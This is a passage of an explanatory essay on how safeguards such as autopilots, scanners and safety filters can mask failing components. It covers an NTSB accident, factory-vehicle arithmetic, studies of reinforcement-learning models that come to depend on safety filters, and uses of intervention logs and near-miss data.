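| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain switches off the autopilot | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of this sequence, the autopilot more than tripled its correction while the bank changed by less than two degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the turning wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. The captain was watching the airspeed and did not have his hands on the wheel. When he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft lost large parts of its tail.

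The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments. His over-reliance on the autopilot contributed, because the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Masking only partly explains the accident, because the instruments showed the bank once it developed and he had about a minute to notice it.

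The same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that week. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude, and mechanics then checked it or replaced parts. The NTSB cited these flights as evidence that a crew has enough time to deal with such a failure. The flights also suggest that a fault survived two rounds of maintenance and did no harm because the crews kept control.

### Safeguards that fail unnoticed

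A broken safeguard makes no visible difference until the machine needs it, which for the factory's scanner is about once every 100 hours. If dirt blinds the scanner, the vehicle behaves normally for 100 hours on average and then hits a person.

If the factory improves the detector until it misses 1 person in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the blinded scanner goes unnoticed for about 1,000 hours. The vehicle is still safer with the better detector, but everyone in the factory has ten times as long to come to rely on a scanner that does not work.

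Runtime monitors can have the same problem. Pereira and Thomas point out that if developers define a model's measure of confidence badly, its incorrect outputs may go undetected. If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, the model may be very good or the monitor's threshold may be wrong, and the alarm log would look the same in either case.

Scheduled tests limit how long a safeguard can be broken without anyone knowing. Suppose the scanner fails at a random moment, the vehicle runs continuously, and technicians test the scanner every T hours. The chance that the vehicle hits someone before the next test is

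1 − (1 − e^(−T/100)) / (T/100)

| Time between tests | Chance of a collision before the next test |
|---|---|
| One year | 99% |
| One week | 52% |
| One day | 11% |
| One eight-hour shift | 4% |

If technicians test the scanner only once a year, the vehicle will almost certainly hit somebody before they find the fault. The test also has to be realistic. Checking the scanner's electronics would not reveal a dirty window, so the technician should put an object in front of the moving vehicle and see whether it stops.

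### Models that depend on their safeguard

A model can learn to rely on a safeguard if the safeguard corrects the model's commands during training. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model that chooses the factory vehicle's speed, and a safety filter limits that speed to 1 m/s near people. If the model proposes 1.1 m/s or 2 m/s near people, the vehicle travels at 1 m/s and the model gets the same reward either way, so the reward doesn't favor the less dangerous proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

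In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained groups of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions, then tested them without the filter. Robots trained with a standard algorithm reached all their goals but collided in 98.3 per cent of runs. An algorithm that learned only from the corrected commands reduced this to 8 per cent. With 16 robots, however, robots trained with either algorithm collided in every run. The filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the robots had never learned to handle them.

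The remedy was to train the robots to copy the filter's responses to artificial near-collisions. They then had no collisions in the original arena, and with 16 robots they collided in 7 per cent of runs. Real drones trained this way reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights. All the robots in the comparison trained with the filter, so the 98.3 per cent figure does not measure how much better they would have done had they trained without it.

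Ordinary tests may not reveal this dependence. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250 for following the path. In some versions, a filter corrected the drone's commands during training, and each correction reduced the drone's reward in proportion to the square of the correction's size. They then scored every version with the filter on and with it off.

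| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the versions with penalty weights of 0.1 and 10 perform almost equally well. With it off, the version with the weight of 0.1 loses 95 per cent of its score, while the other loses nothing. An engineer who tested only the complete system could not tell which version they had. The heavier penalty preserved the drone's ability to follow the path but did not make it safe, because every version sometimes broke the safety limits when the filter was off.

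Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 models and concluded that models "sometimes" come to depend on the safeguard. In one set of spacecraft-docking simulations, the success rate was 92 per cent with the safeguard and 34 per cent without it. Models that balanced a pendulum succeeded every time, with or without it. The outcome also varied with the random numbers used in training, so developers need to repeat the test each time they retrain a model, even if they change nothing else.

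In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), models that started training with a safeguard still performed better after it was removed than models that never had one, because they had already found behaviour that earned a reward. Removing the safeguard gradually led to fewer safety violations than training without one, but some still occurred.

Another answer is to keep the safeguard permanently and accept that the model depends on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" and uses the same filter in operation. The safeguard in *Learning When to Act* (2026) let controllers wait longer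 between commands, which reduced the number of control steps by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84.

This design is reasonable if the filter is reliable. But engineers cannot count the model and the filter as two protections, because the model's commands are likely to be unsafe when the filter fails.

### The same detector at 3 m/s

A change elsewhere in the machine can remove the masking while the model stays the same. Suppose the factory's ten vehicles have just run for a month without an injury, and the managers raise the speed from 2 to 3 m/s. The stopping distance becomes

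3 × 0.5 + 3²/2 = 6 m

but the scanner still triggers at 3.5 m. The vehicle travels 1.5 m before the brakes come on and has 2 m left to brake in, so it hits a person standing still at

√(3² − 2 × 1 × 2) = √5 ≈ 2.2 m/s

This is faster than the 2 m/s at which the old vehicle would have hit them with no scanner at all.

| | At 2 m/s | At 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 3 m | 6 m |
| Frames in which a detection can still prevent a collision, starting from 15 m | About 60 | About 30 |
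| Person steps out 5 m ahead, perfect detector | Stops with 2 m to spare | Hits them at 1.4 m/s |
| Detector misses the person, scanner works | Stops half a metre short | Hits them at 2.2 m/s |
| Scanner range needed, with the same allowances | 3.5 m | 6.6 m |

Even 2.2 m/s would have been too fast, because the vehicle would need just over 3.5 m to stop. The detector's error rate per frame is the same at every speed, so a report on the detector alone would give the managers no reason to hesitate.

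The month without injuries would be misleading too. If the scanner stopped each vehicle once every 100 hours for a person the detector had missed, the ten vehicles would have made about 73 of these stops that month. At the new speed, the vehicle would have hit the person each time.

The factory should therefore repeat its analysis before any change that could affect the masking:

| Change | How the masking could weaken | What to check again |
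|---|---|---|
| Higher speed or heavier load | The vehicle needs more room to stop | Stopping distance and scanner range |
| New site | More people crouch or lie down, or the floor is slippery | How often each situation arises, and braking on that floor |
| New or moved sensor | The camera and scanner have more blind spots in common | Places and postures that defeat both |
| Retrained model | The detector misses different people | The scanner's performance on those people |

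Software updates to the planner or the brakes also belong on the list. A full reassessment for every minor update would be expensive, but for many changes the factory could start with a calculation as short as the one for 3 m/s.

### Recording interventions and injecting errors

The 73 scanner stops would have warned the managers if the vehicles had recorded them. For each stop, the log should include the vehicle's speed, the distance to the person, the detector's output and the last few seconds of images. Those images are also valuable training data because they contain people the detector cannot find. If the factory labelled its recordings with the detector's output, it would label each missed worker as empty floor, and retraining could reinforce the mistake.

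The log should also include disagreements that do not lead to a scanner stop. If the detector reports a person 3 m ahead and the scanner reports nothing, the detector may have mistaken a shadow for a person, or it may have found someone lying below the scanner's plane, which would be the first evidence of a gap in the protection. For feedback systems, the log should record how close the commands come to their limits, so that a worn wheel shows up before the steering can no longer correct for it.

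Engineers should score the model's raw output separately from the vehicle's behaviour. For the detector, they should check a sample of its outputs against images that people have labelled. For a model whose commands pass through a filter, they should record the commands before and after correction, and run the model in simulation with the filter off. If the detector's misses rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000 while collisions stay at zero, the scanner is compensating for three times as many misses and the vehicle has become more dangerous.

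A log contains only errors that have happened, so engineers also need to cause some deliberately. In a closed aisle, they could put a dummy in the vehicle's path and delete the dummy from the detector's output. This tests whether the scanner and brakes together stop the vehicle, and whether the stop appears in the log.

Testers should record how far from the obstacle the vehicle stops, as well as whether it stops. With a new vehicle this gap would average about 40 cm, because the scanner's control cycle adds a short delay. If the gap shrinks to 20 cm over several months, braking may have weakened from 1 to about 0.9 m/s², even though the vehicle has passed every test. The smaller gap would first put at risk a person walking towards the vehicle. Injecting errors tests how well the safeguards work, but not how often the detector makes such errors in normal use.

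### Near misses as a warning of accidents

Near misses are useful as a warning only if they become more common where or when accidents do. Recent studies of human drivers suggest that the two are more common in the same places. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared crashes on roads in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded by Android Auto, Google's in-car software. Roads with more hard braking had a significantly higher crash risk (Arora and Li, 2026, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*). *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) also concludes that braking data can give early signs of higher risk.

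Where hard braking happens can matter too. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with crashes.

These results do not establish that near misses predict accidents. Li and colleagues used braking data that was newer than their crash data, so they could show that the two occur on the same roads, but not that a rise in braking comes before a rise in crashes. A busy or badly designed junction could cause both. The studies give the factory a good reason to look for corners where its vehicles often brake hard, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a detector that needs more interventions will injure more people.

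The evidence from automated cars is weaker. A *disengagement* occurs when a driver has to take over from the automated system. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites older research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. It also reports more than 160,000 disengagements and more than 100 accident reports since 2014, which suggests a ratio nearer 1,600 to 1. These estimates are too far apart for a count of disengagements to be used to calculate a number of accidents.

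One problem is that companies count different things. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) supports ending this requirement because of "intensive overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists what companies must report under rules adopted in April 2026, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The mileage matters because a fleet that drives twice as far should have about twice as many events.

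Within one factory, where the vehicles and the definition stay the same, a count of interventions is more informative. The scanners on ten vehicles would make about 17 stops a week for people the detector missed. If a retrained detector missed twice as many people, the count would rise to about 34, too large a jump to be plausible as chance. On the earlier figures, the same vehicles would have a dangerous event only about every six weeks, so the factory might need months to notice the change from injuries alone.

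However, the count is easy to lower without reducing the system's errors. If managers reward a low number of scanner stops, someone could shorten the scanner's range to 3 m. The vehicle would then stop less often for people at the edge of its path, but it would have no spare distance when it did stop.

The number of scanner stops can also fall while the danger rises, even if nobody has tampered with the scanner. In the earlier example, maintenance work put more people below the scanner's plane, and dangerous events became ten times as common. The scanner would then stop vehicles for 90 per cent of the people the detector misses instead of 99 per cent, so the number of stops would fall by about 9 per cent. The factory would need its ceiling cameras, or regular tests with a dummy on the floor, to discover the increased danger.
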